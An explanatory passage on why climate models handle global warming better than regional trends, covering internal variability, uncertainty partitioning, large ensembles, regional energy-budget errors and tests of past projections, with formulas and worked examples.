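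Models may also underestimate how much passing storms help keep the jet stream in its new position after it shifts. Weisheimer and colleagues report that this feedback is too weak over the North Atlantic in almost all current climate models. The simulated jet would then return to normal too soon, and influences from the tropics would have less effect on the seasonal average.

*Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) proposes a related idea, that the atmosphere tends to settle into a few preferred patterns but leaves them too readily in models. Forecasts made weeks ahead offer some support. *Development of the signal-to-noise paradox in subseasonal forecasting models* found no paradox in weeks 1 and 2 but did find one later, especially over the North Atlantic, and linked it to large-scale pressure patterns that decay too quickly. However, preliminary results presented at the workshop showed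 only a weak problem at around 30 days and none further ahead.

Coarse grids could contribute to all of these faults. In one set of decadal forecasts, a finer grid improved both skill and the signal-to-noise ratio, but it is unclear which part of the change helped. The workshop participants expected several causes to act together. They thought the resolution that may be needed would take too much computing power for current global seasonal and decadal forecasts.

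### Consequences for regional projections

If models also respond too weakly to greenhouse gases, their projections would understate forced changes in winds, storms and rain in the affected regions and overstate how much of the future change is unpredictable natural variation. *Mitigation needed to avoid unprecedented multi-decadal North Atlantic Oscillation magnitude* (2025) allows for the paradox in its projections and finds that, under high emissions, the NAO averaged over decades would rise to unprecedented levels.

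Correcting for a weak response could shrink or even reverse some regional changes while enlarging others. Suppose a model projects 4% more winter rain because warmer air holds more moisture, and 2% less because storms move away, for a total increase of 2%. If storm tracks in the real world respond twice as strongly, rainfall does not change, and if they respond three times as strongly, it decreases by 2%.

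There is some evidence that models respond too weakly to outside drivers. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which simulated winds responded too little to volcanic eruptions, ozone changes and the loss of Arctic sea ice. Shaw and colleagues note that current models also poorly capture how much the winter jet over the North Atlantic strengthened between 1951 and 2020. However, natural variability there is large and models have difficulty simulating it, so this mismatch alone does not establish that they respond too weakly to outside drivers.

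Hindcasts also cannot show whether the problem extends beyond a decade, because they reach only about that far ahead and their skill comes partly from the starting state. A model could underestimate the effects of ocean temperatures and still respond correctly to greenhouse gases. Smith and colleagues leave the question open.

Even if it does, researchers do not know how large a correction to apply. In one seasonal system, the signal in the winter NAO index was about half as strong as it should have been. Nearly all of that shortfall came from winters with a negative NAO, when high pressure blocks the westerlies. The signal was about the right size for patterns with strong westerlies, so doubling the system's response everywhere would have made those forecasts worse.

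## Natural variability and the size of the regional climate signal

Even a climate model with exactly the right response to greenhouse gases could not predict how much one region will warm over the next 30 years. The region's trend will combine the forced response with internal variability, most of which is unpredictable more than a few years ahead. Much of this variability cancels in a global average, but in a single region it can be as large as the forced response.

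### Averaging over space

Suppose greenhouse gases warm n places by the same amount F, and each place's temperature also varies naturally with a standard deviation of σ. The average over all n places still warms by F. If the natural variations are independent of each other, their standard deviation in the average is only σ/√n, so the ratio of forced warming to internal variability is

F / (σ/√n) = √n × F/σ.

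Averaging 100 independent areas therefore raises the ratio tenfold. If each area varies by 1.0 °C from year to year, the average varies by 0.1 °C. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, estimate that the real global mean varied by about that much, 0.10 °C, around its long-term trend from 1950 to 2007.

Here n counts independent areas, not weather stations. Two towns 50 km apart have mostly the same warm and cold years, so including the second town in an average removes little noise. If the Earth had 100 independent areas of equal size, each would be about 2,300 km across.

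Correlation between places limits how much averaging can help. If every pair of places has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the correlation between places is ρ = 0.5 and the noise at each has standard deviation σ, averaging 100 places lowers the noise only to 0.71σ, and adding more places hardly lowers it further. This limit often applies to averages within one country. A global average is less noisy because a wind pattern that warms one region usually cools another.

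Averaging over a large area also works well for temperature because the forced response is warming almost everywhere, though land warms more than ocean and the Arctic warms most. Rainfall increases in some regions and decreases in others, so averaging can cancel the forced change along with the natural variability.

### How uncertain a trend is

The same difference in noise affects trends. If a straight line is fitted to N years of data, the standard error of its slope is

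SE = s / √[Σ(i − ī)²] = s × √[12/(N³ − N)] ≈ s × √(12/N³),

where i numbers the years, ī is their average and s is the standard deviation of the yearly values around the line. The uncertainty falls quickly with N because a longer record has more points and also spreads them over a longer time. Doubling the length of the record reduces the standard error by a factor of 2.8.

Suppose yearly noise is 1.0 °C in one region and 0.1 °C in the global mean. For a 30-year trend, √(12/27,000) is 0.021, so the regional trend has a standard error of 0.021 °C per year, or 0.21 °C per decade. The global trend has a standard error of 0.021 °C per decade. The table also gives the chance of a cooling trend if the forced warming is 0.2 °C per decade in both cases.

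| Length of record | Standard error, region (°C per decade) | Standard error, globe (°C per decade) | Chance that the region cools | Chance that the globe cools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 | 0.11 | 43% | 3% |
| 20 years | 0.39 | 0.039 | 30% | below 0.1% |
| 30 years | 0.21 | 0.021 | 17% | below 0.1% |
| 50 years | 0.098 | 0.0098 | 2% | below 0.1% |

About one such region in six would cool over 30 years, although greenhouse gases were warming all of them.

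These figures assume that each year's noise is independent of the last. If warm years tend to follow warm years, a record contains less independent information than its length suggests. Thompson, Barnes and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Role of Internal Climate Variability in Future Climate Trends*, allow for this by multiplying the standard error by

√{(N − 2) / [N(1 − r)/(1 + r) − 2]},

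where r is the correlation between one year's noise and the next. With r = 0.5 and N = 30, the factor is 1.87, which raises the regional standard error from 0.21 to 0.39 °C per decade. The global mean includes the oceans, which hold heat from one year to the next, so the table probably understates its uncertainty.

The simple formula works better over land. In the climate model that Thompson and colleagues used, seasonal temperature and precipitation had little correlation from one year to the next at nearly all land locations. Their rule of thumb for such places is that the 95% margin of error on the total change over 50 years is about equal to the standard deviation of single-year values. The example region would therefore have a margin of ±1.0 °C, as large as its forced warming over 50 years.

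To test the formula, researchers measured the size of the yearly variations in 500 years of a control run, a simulation in which greenhouse gases stay constant. They used this to predict how much 50-year trends would differ among 40 runs of the same model with rising greenhouse gases. Over much of the globe, the predicted and actual spreads were statistically indistinguishable. At many land locations, the margin of error was about half the size of the forced warming.

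### Time of emergence

The time of emergence is when the forced change at a place first exceeds the local natural variability by a chosen factor and stays above it. For steady warming of b per year, yearly noise of σ and a factor of k, it comes after

t = kσ/b

years. Suppose a tropical town warms by 0.02 °C per year and has yearly noise of 0.4 °C, while a northern town warms by 0.04 °C per year and has noise of 1.5 °C. With k = 2, the signal emerges after 40 years in the tropical town and after 75 years in the northern one, which warms twice as fast.

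Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020), in *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, found that observed changes in temperature and rainfall have clearly emerged from internal variability in many regions, and that tropical temperatures have changed most relative to that variability. A Climate Lab Book post about the same research, *From the familiar to the unknown*, gives the example of the Americas, where the north has warmed more but the change is more apparent in the tropics. People and ecosystems used to a narrow range of temperatures may therefore face unfamiliar conditions first, even where the warming is modest.

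How quickly a climate signal emerges also depends on the quantity measured. Hawkins and colleagues found that changes in extreme rainfall are emerging faster than changes in average rainfall over many parts of the United Kingdom.

A trend can be detected long before the signal emerges from yearly noise. With noise of 1.0 °C and warming of 0.2 °C per decade, the trend reaches twice its standard error after about 49 years, but the warming takes 100 years to reach twice the yearly noise. A time of emergence therefore means little without its threshold, baseline period and the averaging time used for the noise.

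### Internal variability, models and scenarios

A projection is also uncertain because models respond differently to the same greenhouse gases and because nobody knows future emissions. Hawkins and Sutton compared these sources of uncertainty using 15 models from CMIP3, an earlier phase of the intercomparison project, each run with three emissions scenarios. They divided the total variance T for a given region and lead time as

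T(t) = I + M(t) + S(t),

where I is the variance from internal variability, M from differences between models and S from differences between scenarios.

Their method first fits a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each run's temperatures from 1950 to 2099. The curve represents the forced response, and the deviations from it represent internal variability. Internal variability (I) is measured as the variance of these deviations, averaged over the models and held constant in time. Model uncertainty (M) is the variance between the models' curves within a scenario, averaged over the three scenarios. Scenario uncertainty (S) is the variance between the scenarios' average curves. Models that best reproduced recent global warming count for more in M and S.

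For example, suppose I is 0.04, M is 0.05 and S is 0.01, all in °C². The total is 0.10, so internal variability accounts for 40% of the variance. The 90% range extends 1.65 × √0.10, or about 0.52 °C, either side of the average projection. Halving the standard deviation of internal variability would cut I to 0.01 but narrow the range by only 16%, because M and S would stay the same.

For the first decade ahead, Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability accounts for 40–60% of the uncertainty in decadal temperature in most regions, and more in North Africa and northern Europe. By the fourth decade, differences between models are the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of emissions scenario contributes most over much of the globe, though differences between models still dominate at high latitudes.

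A large ensemble is a set of many runs of one model that differ only in their starting state. *Quantifying the role of internal variability in the temperature we expect* used six large ensembles and found that internal variability dominates the range of possible 15-year temperature trends from 2019, while structural differences between models have little influence.

Hawkins and Sutton also calculated fractional uncertainty, which is the 90% range divided by the projected change G:

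fractional uncertainty = 1.65 × √T(t) / G(t).

Uncertainty as a fraction of the projected temperature change is high at first because the forced change is still small compared with internal variability. It falls as the change grows, then rises again once the emissions scenarios diverge. It is lowest about 40 years ahead for global temperature and around 65 years ahead for the British Isles. These figures are not strictly comparable because the global one is based on warming since 2000 and the British one on warming from the 1971–2000 average. With the earlier baseline, the global minimum is less pronounced.

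A simplified calculation shows why more noise delays the minimum. Suppose the warming is gt, internal variability has a constant standard deviation i, differences between models grow as mt and differences between scenarios grow as ct². Apart from the factor of 1.65, the fractional uncertainty is

√[(i/gt)² + (m/g)² + (ct/g)²].

As lead time t increases, the internal variability part of the fractional uncertainty shrinks as i/t, the scenario part grows as ct, and the model part stays constant. The total is smallest at t = √(i/c), so a region with four times the internal variability reaches its minimum at twice the lead time. The actual minimum also depends on how fast the models and scenarios diverge in each region.

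Hawkins and Sutton divide the projected warming by the total uncertainty, including differences between models and between scenarios, whereas the signal-to-noise ratios earlier in this section divide by internal variability alone. Hawkins and Sutton's ratio is higher for Africa than for the globe because internal variability and differences between models are relatively small in the tropics. It is particularly low for Greenland, which they attribute to uncertainty about high-latitude feedbacks.

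Better models could narrow the disagreement over Greenland, but they cannot predict internal variability decades ahead. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that, for decadal averages over regions about 2,000 km wide, differences between models matter more than internal variability. They saw considerable room for research to narrow the range of regional projections.

### Noise mistaken for disagreement between models

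That conclusion depends on the fitted curves. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2014) point out in *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years* that such a curve follows natural swings lasting more than a few decades. The method therefore counts those swings as part of the forced response. Two runs of the same model can have different curves, as though they came from two models with different responses to greenhouse gases.

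In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020), Lehner, Deser and colleagues repeated the analysis with large ensembles from seven models, each with 16 to 100 runs. They estimated each model's forced response by averaging its runs instead of fitting a curve. The variance between these averages gives the model uncertainty, and the variance between runs of the same model gives the internal variability. Most of the ensembles covered only one emissions scenario, so they estimated the scenario uncertainty from CMIP5.

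They also measured the error in the older method by treating the runs of one model as if each came from a different model and fitting a curve to each run. The correct model uncertainty was zero, so any that the method produced was noise wrongly counted as disagreement between models.

This error peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty in global temperature around 2020 (8–20% depending on the model) and fell below 5% by 2040. For global precipitation, it peaked at about 25%. For temperature over the British Isles, the peak ranged from 10% to 50%. For summer rain in the Sahel, the error remained large throughout the century.

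Errors in individual fitted curves matter less when many models are used, but the remaining effect can still be substantial at small scales. Lehner and colleagues divided the globe into grid cells 2.5° wide, or about 280 km at the equator, and calculated how much of the uncertainty in decadal precipitation came from differences between models. For the fourth decade, the global average was 59% using the older method applied to CMIP5 and 34% using the large ensembles. Lehner and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the fitted curves, although the two sets of models also differ.

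Winter precipitation near Seattle is an extreme case. Internal variability still accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in its decadal average at the end of the century. Even if all the models agreed and future emissions were known, the range of possible outcomes would narrow by no more than about 16%, because the range scales with the square root of the variance and √0.7 is about 0.84.

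The large ensembles also show that internal variability can change as the climate warms. Near Seattle, decadal variations in winter precipitation increase slightly. Over the Southern Ocean, decadal temperature variations decrease, possibly because there is less sea ice. By mid-century, the contribution of internal variability there is less than half what it would be if variability stayed constant. In parts of Europe, summer temperatures become more variable from year to year as the land surface and the atmosphere influence each other more strongly.

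### Opposite trends from one model

Maps from a large ensemble show how different the next 50 years could look under the same emissions. Deser and colleagues ran CCSM3, a model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, 40 times. All 40 runs had the same greenhouse gases and began with the same ocean, land and sea ice. They differed only in their starting weather, which each run took from a different day in December 1999 or January 2000.

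The researchers calculated each run's trend from 2010 to 2060 and split it into a forced part, which is the average of all 40 runs, and an internal part, which is the remainder. The table shows pairs of contrasting runs, averaged over the contiguous United States.

| Change from 2010 to 2060 | Forced part | Internal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature, run with least warming | +2.1 °C | −1.3 °C | +0.8 °C |
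| Winter temperature, run with most warming | +2.1 °C | +1.3 °C | +3.4 °C |
| Summer precipitation, a drying run | +0.13 mm per day | −0.31 mm per day | −0.18 mm per day |
| Summer precipitation, a wetter run | +0.13 mm per day | +0.31 mm per day | +0.44 mm per day |

In the run with the least winter warming, parts of the eastern United States cooled slightly while areas near the Arctic coast warmed by more than 6 °C. In the run that warmed most, strong warming extended south across much of the continent. The two maps differ enough that they could be mistaken for results from models with quite different responses to greenhouse gases.

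The internal trends cover large areas because they come mainly from changes in the winds. In one run, winter air pressure over the North Pacific rose by about 6 hPa over the 50 years, which brought more cold northern air into Canada. In another it fell by a similar amount, which brought mild ocean air into western Canada and more precipitation to the coasts of Canada and southern Alaska. The forced pressure trends were only 1–2 hPa.

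A single pattern centred on the North Pacific accounted for 59% of the differences in winter pressure trends between runs. Averaging over a country the size of the United States may therefore remove little noise, because large parts of it warm or cool together and much of the offsetting change occurs elsewhere, such as in northern Canada and Alaska.

When Deser and colleagues statistically removed the effects of three pressure patterns, the maps from different runs became much more alike. The ratio of forced temperature trends to internal variability rose from about 3 to 6 in CCSM3, and from about 4 to 12 in a 17-run ensemble from a second model, ECHAM5. The larger gain may partly reflect overfitting, since three patterns can match much of the variation among only 17 runs by chance.

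This adjustment helps researchers compare models, but it does not narrow the forecast for a region, because nobody can predict the particular sequence of winds the real atmosphere will have 50 years ahead. The experiment may also understate the range of outcomes, because all the runs began with the same ocean conditions.

### Temperature compared with rain

Deser and colleagues calculated the ratio of the forced 50-year trend to the standard deviation of trends across runs. The table gives averages over North America. These ratios leave out differences between models and scenarios, so they are not comparable with those of Hawkins and Sutton.

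| | CCSM3, winter | CCSM3, summer | ECHAM5, winter | ECHAM5, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Precipitation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If trends follow a normal distribution, a place with a ratio of 2.6 has only about a 0.5% chance of a trend opposite in sign to the forced response. The chance is 18% with a ratio of 0.9 and 31% with a ratio of 0.5. A model could therefore have the correct forced change in rainfall and still often appear to get the direction wrong.

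Counting the runs that show each change gives a similar result. In both models, the chance of winter warming between 2010 and 2060 is above 95% at all but a few places in North America. Northern Canada generally has a better than 85% chance of wetter winters, while broad areas of the eastern United States are about equally likely to have wetter or drier ones. In summer, much of the continent is about equally likely to become wetter or drier.

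Over shorter periods, even the direction of temperature trends is uncertain in some places. From 2010 to 2035, the chance of winter warming falls to 55–75% in parts of north-western and south-eastern North America, depending on the model. In the western United States it stays above 95%.

Lehner and colleagues found a similar contrast when they mapped the sources of uncertainty worldwide. The next table gives each source's share of the uncertainty in grid-cell temperature, averaged over the globe. They reported the model and scenario shares, and the share from internal variability is the remainder.

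| Decade | Models used | Internal variability | Differences between models | Emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| | CMIP6 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| | CMIP6 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| | CMIP6 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

Internal variability's share of the uncertainty is nearly the same in both sets of models, although it is probably underestimated because these calculations use fitted curves. The other shares differ partly because the emissions scenarios begin to diverge after 2005 in CMIP5 but only after 2014 in CMIP6. CMIP6 also includes models that warm more strongly, which increases the disagreement between models.

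For precipitation, internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty worldwide in the first decade and remains important in the fourth, especially outside the tropics. In the tropics, differences between models start to dominate by then. Emissions also affect rainfall, but in most places, even late in the century, the differences between emissions scenarios are small compared with internal variability and disagreement between models.

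The tropics have some of the clearest temperature signals but uncertain rainfall projections. A planner there can be more confident in projected warming than in projected rainfall changes, even when both come from the same model.

### Whether models have the right amount of noise

All these estimates depend on how variable the simulated climate is. Thompson and colleagues note that an error in a model's internal variability leads directly to an error in the uncertainty of its trends. If a model makes a region's year-to-year variations 30% too small, the margin of error on the region's trends will also be 30% too small, provided the simulated variations persist for as long as real ones.

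The share of uncertainty that comes from internal variability differs considerably between models, so at least some of the models must be wrong. In the large ensembles that Lehner and colleagues used, internal variability accounts for between 40% and 80% of the uncertainty in decadal Sahel rainfall in the first half of the century, depending on the model.

Climate models seem to reproduce the size of variations over a decade or so fairly well. Deser and colleagues filtered out fluctuations shorter than eight years and compared their two models with North American observations from 1900 to 2010. The simulated variability of temperature, precipitation and pressure was mostly within 20–30% of the observed values. The models were too variable in some cases, including CCSM3's summer temperatures.

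Global temperature may also vary too much from decade to decade in models. Hawkins and Sutton estimated a standard deviation of about 0.05 °C for decadal averages in the CMIP3 models and about 0.02 °C in observations. They cautioned that fitting a curve to the short observational record may remove some of the real variability.

A century of measurements contains too few temperature swings lasting many decades to test whether models simulate them realistically, so researchers turn to proxies, which are natural records of past climate such as tree rings, corals and sediments. In *Regional but not global temperature variability underestimated by climate models*, Laepple, Ziegler and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies that compared models with proxies over the past several thousand years. The studies largely agreed that models simulate global temperature variability realistically. At local and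 regional scales, most studies found that models matched the proxies or gave mixed results for year-to-year changes, but most found that models varied too little over several decades to centuries.

Errors in the proxies could explain some of this mismatch. A sediment core may record a local change in ocean currents or a shift in the season when organisms grew, which would make past temperatures look more variable than they were. But burrowing animals mix sediment layers and smooth out real changes, and the usual ways of processing tree rings can remove slow variations. Laepple and colleagues report that a mismatch remains after corrections for known errors, and that different kinds of proxies give consistent results. They conclude that faults in the models probably contribute substantially to the mismatch.

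A model could have the right global variability but too little regional variability if the areas that warm and cool together are too large in the model. In the models, these areas grow from about 1,500 km across on timescales of two years to 8,000 km on timescales of 400 years, while the proxies suggest that they may stay at about 3,000 km on the longer timescales. When the areas are smaller, more independent variations cancel in the global mean, so each region must vary more to produce the same global variability. The number of areas that fit on the globe is inversely proportional to the square of their width, so replacing 8,000 km areas with 3,000 km ones would require about (8/3)², or 7, times as much regional variance. This is a rough calculation, and Laepple and colleagues describe their own estimate of the areas' size as speculative.

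Possible causes include ocean eddies that the models represent poorly, too much mixing of heat between regions, and missing changes in vegetation and ice sheets. Regional responses to volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun may also be too weak or too uniform. Laepple and colleagues suggest that a lack of persistence in regional climate could also help explain the signal-to-noise paradox.

Hébert and Laepple (2023), in *Emergence of Low-Frequency Temperature Variability in Instrumental Data and Model Simulations*, found that CMIP6 models do not systematically reproduce a relationship in thermometer records that concerns the origin of slow temperature variations. They regard this as a fundamental fault in the simulations.

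Slow variations can strongly affect a trend while hardly changing the yearly noise. Suppose a region has yearly noise of 1.0 °C, and a natural 100-year cycle also warms and cools it by up to 0.3 °C around its average. The cycle raises the standard deviation of yearly temperatures by only about 2%, which would be very hard to detect in a short record. But it can add or remove 0.6 °C over 50 years, compared with a margin of about 1.0 °C from the yearly noise alone.

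If models lack such variations, their projected ranges for regional climate are too narrow. Laepple and colleagues warn that studies could also attribute regional changes to human activity too readily, because the models would underestimate regional natural variability. This concern applies much less to global warming, since the models' global temperature variability agrees with the proxies.

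## Why models match global warming but miss some regional trends

Natural variability can make a region's observed trend differ from a correct projection. Models can also get the forced response wrong, and this is a bigger problem for single regions than for the whole planet, because the planet's energy budget limits the error in a model's global mean temperature but does not limit regional errors in the same way.

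### The energy budget and errors that cancel

Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that the Earth loses to space. Scientists call the resulting imbalance radiative forcing, F, and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). As the surface warms by T degrees, the planet sheds an extra λ watts per square metre for each degree, after allowing for changes in clouds, water vapour and ice. The heat left over, N, goes mostly into the ocean:

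N = F − λT, which gives T = (F − N)/λ.

A model with roughly the right global values of F, N and λ will therefore have roughly the right global warming, even if it puts the warming in the wrong places. For a single region i, the budget has another term:

Tᵢ = (Fᵢ − Nᵢ + Hᵢ)/λᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the change in the heat that winds and ocean currents bring into the region. Heat that enters one region has left another, so the H terms add up to zero over the globe.

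For example, suppose the planet is divided into four regions of equal area. In each, F − N is 2 W/m² and λ is 2 W/m² per degree, so every region would warm by 1.0 °C if the winds and currents stayed the same. The table shows what happens when they change differently in a model than in the real world.

| Region | Real change in heat brought in (W/m²) | Real warming | Model's change in heat brought in (W/m²) | Model's warming | Error |
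|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 1.5 °C | +0.4 | 1.2 °C | −0.3 °C |
| B | +0.2 | 1.1 °C | −0.6 | 0.7 °C | −0.4 °C |
| C | −0.4 | 0.8 °C | +0.4 | 1.2 °C | +0.4 °C |
| D | −0.8 | 0.6 °C | −0.2 | 0.9 °C | +0.3 °C |
| Globe | 0 | 1.0 °C | 0 | 1.0 °C | 0 |

The model's global warming is exactly right, although its typical regional error is about 0.35 °C.

The errors cancel exactly here only because λ is the same everywhere. If a model wrongly moves 0.4 W/m² from a region where λ is 2 to one where λ is 1, the first region cools by 0.2 °C and the second warms by 0.4 °C, so the mean of the four regions rises by 0.05 °C. On the real Earth, λ varies by region, partly because clouds respond differently. A regional error can therefore affect the global mean, but by much less than it affects the region.

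Fᵢ also varies between regions. Carbon dioxide spreads evenly through the atmosphere, but aerosols, fine particles from burning fuel and other sources, stay in the air for only about a week, so their cooling is strongest near the factories and cities that emit them. Irrigation, crops and soil moisture also affect local temperatures, and models represent some of these influences poorly or leave them out.

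### Changes driven by warming and changes driven by winds

Theory, observations and models mostly agree on the changes that follow directly from higher temperatures, such as an increase in moisture. Air near saturation holds 6–7% more water vapour per degree of warming, according to *Towards predictive understanding of regional climate change* (Xie, Deser and colleagues, 2015). Global rainfall increases by only 2–3% per degree, because condensing water releases heat that the atmosphere can radiate away only at a limited rate. If each kilogram of rising air carries 6.5% more moisture but total rainfall grows by 2.5%, the amount of rising air must fall by about 4%. Models accordingly predict that the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics will slow.

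Rainfall in one region depends on both moisture and winds. If q is the moisture in the air and v is the rate at which winds bring that air in, the supply of water is roughly q × v, and for small changes

Δ(qv)/(qv) ≈ Δq/q + Δv/v.

The first term on the right is the thermodynamic part of the change, which comes from warming and moisture. The second is the dynamic part, which comes from changes in circulation. Suppose two models give a region 7% more moisture, but the inflow of air weakens by 4% in one and by 10% in the other. The region's water supply then rises by 3% in the first model and falls by 4% in the second, because their circulation changes differ.

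When Xie and colleagues separated these parts for the tropics, they found that the dynamic part accounts for most of the disagreement between models about rainfall. This disagreement originates in the ocean. Fast-moving waves in the atmosphere keep the air several kilometres up at about the same temperature across the tropics, so air rises most readily where the sea below is warmer than in the rest of the tropics. Rain therefore tends to increase where the sea warms more than the tropical average, and models that project different patterns of ocean warming put the extra rain in different places.

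Changes in circulation are harder to predict than changes in temperature and moisture because there are competing theories and natural variability is large. But models also get some temperature and moisture trends wrong. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that humidity near the ground in dry regions has not risen on average, although models show it rising nearly as fast as the air's capacity to hold water. Models do reproduce some circulation trends, such as the weakening of the summer jet stream over Eurasia, which researchers attribute to aerosols.

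### A rain belt in the wrong place

A model can have the right change in circulation and still get the local trend backwards. Suppose a tropical rain belt brings 10 mm of rain a day at its centre and 1 mm a day less for each degree of latitude away from it. The real belt lies at 8°N, but a model places it at 12°N. A town at 10°N gets 8 mm a day in both cases, so the model matches its present rainfall. If warming moves both belts north by one degree, the centre of the real belt gets closer to the town, and rainfall there rises to 9 mm a day. The centre of the model's belt moves farther away, so the model shows rainfall falling to 7 mm a day. A misplaced storm track, the band of latitudes that most mid-latitude storms follow, has the same effect on places along its edges.

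Aerosols cooled the Northern Hemisphere more than the Southern in the 20th century, which pushed the tropical rain belt south and contributed to the drying of the African Sahel between the 1950s and the 1980s. A model that has too little aerosol cooling, or puts the rain belt too far north or south, would simulate that drying inaccurately.

European rainfall shows how much local errors can depend on the large-scale flow. Over the past century, winters have become wetter in north-western Europe, and summers have become wetter along many of its coasts. In *SST and circulation trend biases cause an underestimation of European precipitation trends*, van Haren, van Oldenborgh and colleagues found that 23 global models mostly failed to reproduce these trends, as did regional models that took the conditions at their edges from global models. But a similar set of regional models given observed winds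 and sea temperatures for 1961–2000 produced trends much closer to reality. The winds mattered most in winter, while sea temperatures were important in summer near the North Sea and Atlantic coasts.

The regional models could therefore simulate rain from weather patterns reasonably well, and most of the error came from the patterns supplied by the global models. The experiment does not show why the global models had the wrong patterns, and natural variability may account for part of the difference.

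### The record of global projections

Modellers sometimes adjust uncertain numbers in their models with past temperatures in mind, so reproducing those temperatures is not always an independent test. Projections of years that had not yet happened give a better test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections of global temperature with observations. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the first three IPCC reports. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came first.

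In the first test, a projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero. Of the 17 projections, ten passed, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

A projection also depends on the emissions it assumes, so the second test compared warming per unit of forcing:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 W/m² × ΔT/ΔF.

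The transient climate response is how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. That doubling produces a forcing of 3.7 W/m², so if the planet warms by 1.0 °C while human-caused forcing grows by 2.0 W/m², the implied response is 1.0 × 3.7 / 2.0 = 1.85 °C. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score for each projection's warming trend, using a forecast of no warming as the reference. The average score was 0.69 in both tests. Forecasting no change was a serious alternative in the 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for several decades.

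James Hansen's 1988 projections show why the second test matters. Hansen and his co-authors called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of their three emissions paths, and it overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. But its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54/1.27), which is within the uncertainty. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives trends since 1984 of 0.29 °C per decade for Scenario B and 0.23 °C per decade for observations.

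Errors can cancel within a global projection as well. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for its warming rate but 0.41 for its warming per unit of forcing. Projections also pass a test more easily when the uncertainty is large. For the third IPCC report, which had only 16 years of later observations, the skill score for warming per unit of forcing could have been anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

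By 2025, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). Zeke Hausfather compared newer models with observed temperatures up to 2025 in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*.

| Models | Average model warming since 1970 | Observed warming since the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, run around 2004 | Close to observed | Faster than the models' range |
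| CMIP5, run around 2011 | About 10% too fast | Near the top of the range, and above it for the last 18 years |
| CMIP6, run around 2020 | About 23% too fast | Close to the models' average |
| CMIP6 without the most sensitive models | Similar to CMIP5 | Within the range |

The full CMIP6 average is too high because some models warm by more than 5 °C when carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC considered such values unlikely, and many researchers now leave those models out when they average projections.

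Older models have matched the last 15 years less well, because the world warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade. Part of this warming was probably natural, since the period began with a strong La Niña, which cools the planet, and included an El Niño in 2024, which warms it. Hausfather estimates the human-caused rate at about 0.27 °C per decade and thinks it is too early to tell whether the most sensitive models were right after all.

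### Testing trends across the whole map

Regional projections are harder to test because each place has had only one history. An observed trend that falls outside the range of 95% of model runs could be due to chance. But if the models are reliable, such trends should occur in only about 5% of places, so researchers can test the models across a whole map at once.

*Reliability of regional climate model trends* (van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues, 2013) compared observed trends since 1950 with 91 runs from 37 CMIP5 models. It ranked the observed trend among the simulated trends at each point on a grid, then counted how often the observed trend fell in each part of the models' range. If the range correctly describes the uncertainty, the observed trend should fall in the lowest tenth of the simulated trends in about a tenth of places, and the same should hold for every other tenth.

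The CMIP5 models passed this test for temperature, but for the wrong reason. Suppose a region warms 1.5 times as fast as the globe. A model in which the region warms only as fast as the globe can still produce the correct local trend if its global warming is 1.5 times too large. The models' global warming rates varied so widely that their range of local trends included most observations.

To remove this effect, van Oldenborgh and colleagues divided each model's local warming by its own global warming. The observed pattern then fell outside the models' range too often. Their plain-language account, *Verification of regional model trends* (2013), reports that observed trends in temperature and annual rainfall were in the extreme 5% of the range two to four times as often as they should have been. In the Netherlands, 84% of the models had a smaller warming trend than observed, and dividing out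 global warming raised that share to 94%.

In a separate test, Bhend and Whetton (2013), in *Consistency of simulated and observed regional changes in temperature, sea level pressure*, and precipitation, compared 50-year trends per degree of global warming in 24 CMIP3 and 26 CMIP5 models. For each model and grid box, they calculated

z = (A_obs − A_mod) / √(SE_obs² + SE_mod²/N),

where A_obs is the observed trend, A_mod is the average trend of the model's N runs, and SE_obs and SE_mod are the standard errors of a single trend. For example, suppose a place has warmed by 1.5 °C per degree of global warming with a standard error of 0.2, and four runs of a model average 0.8 °C with a standard error of 0.3 each. Then z is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, which is very unlikely to be chance.

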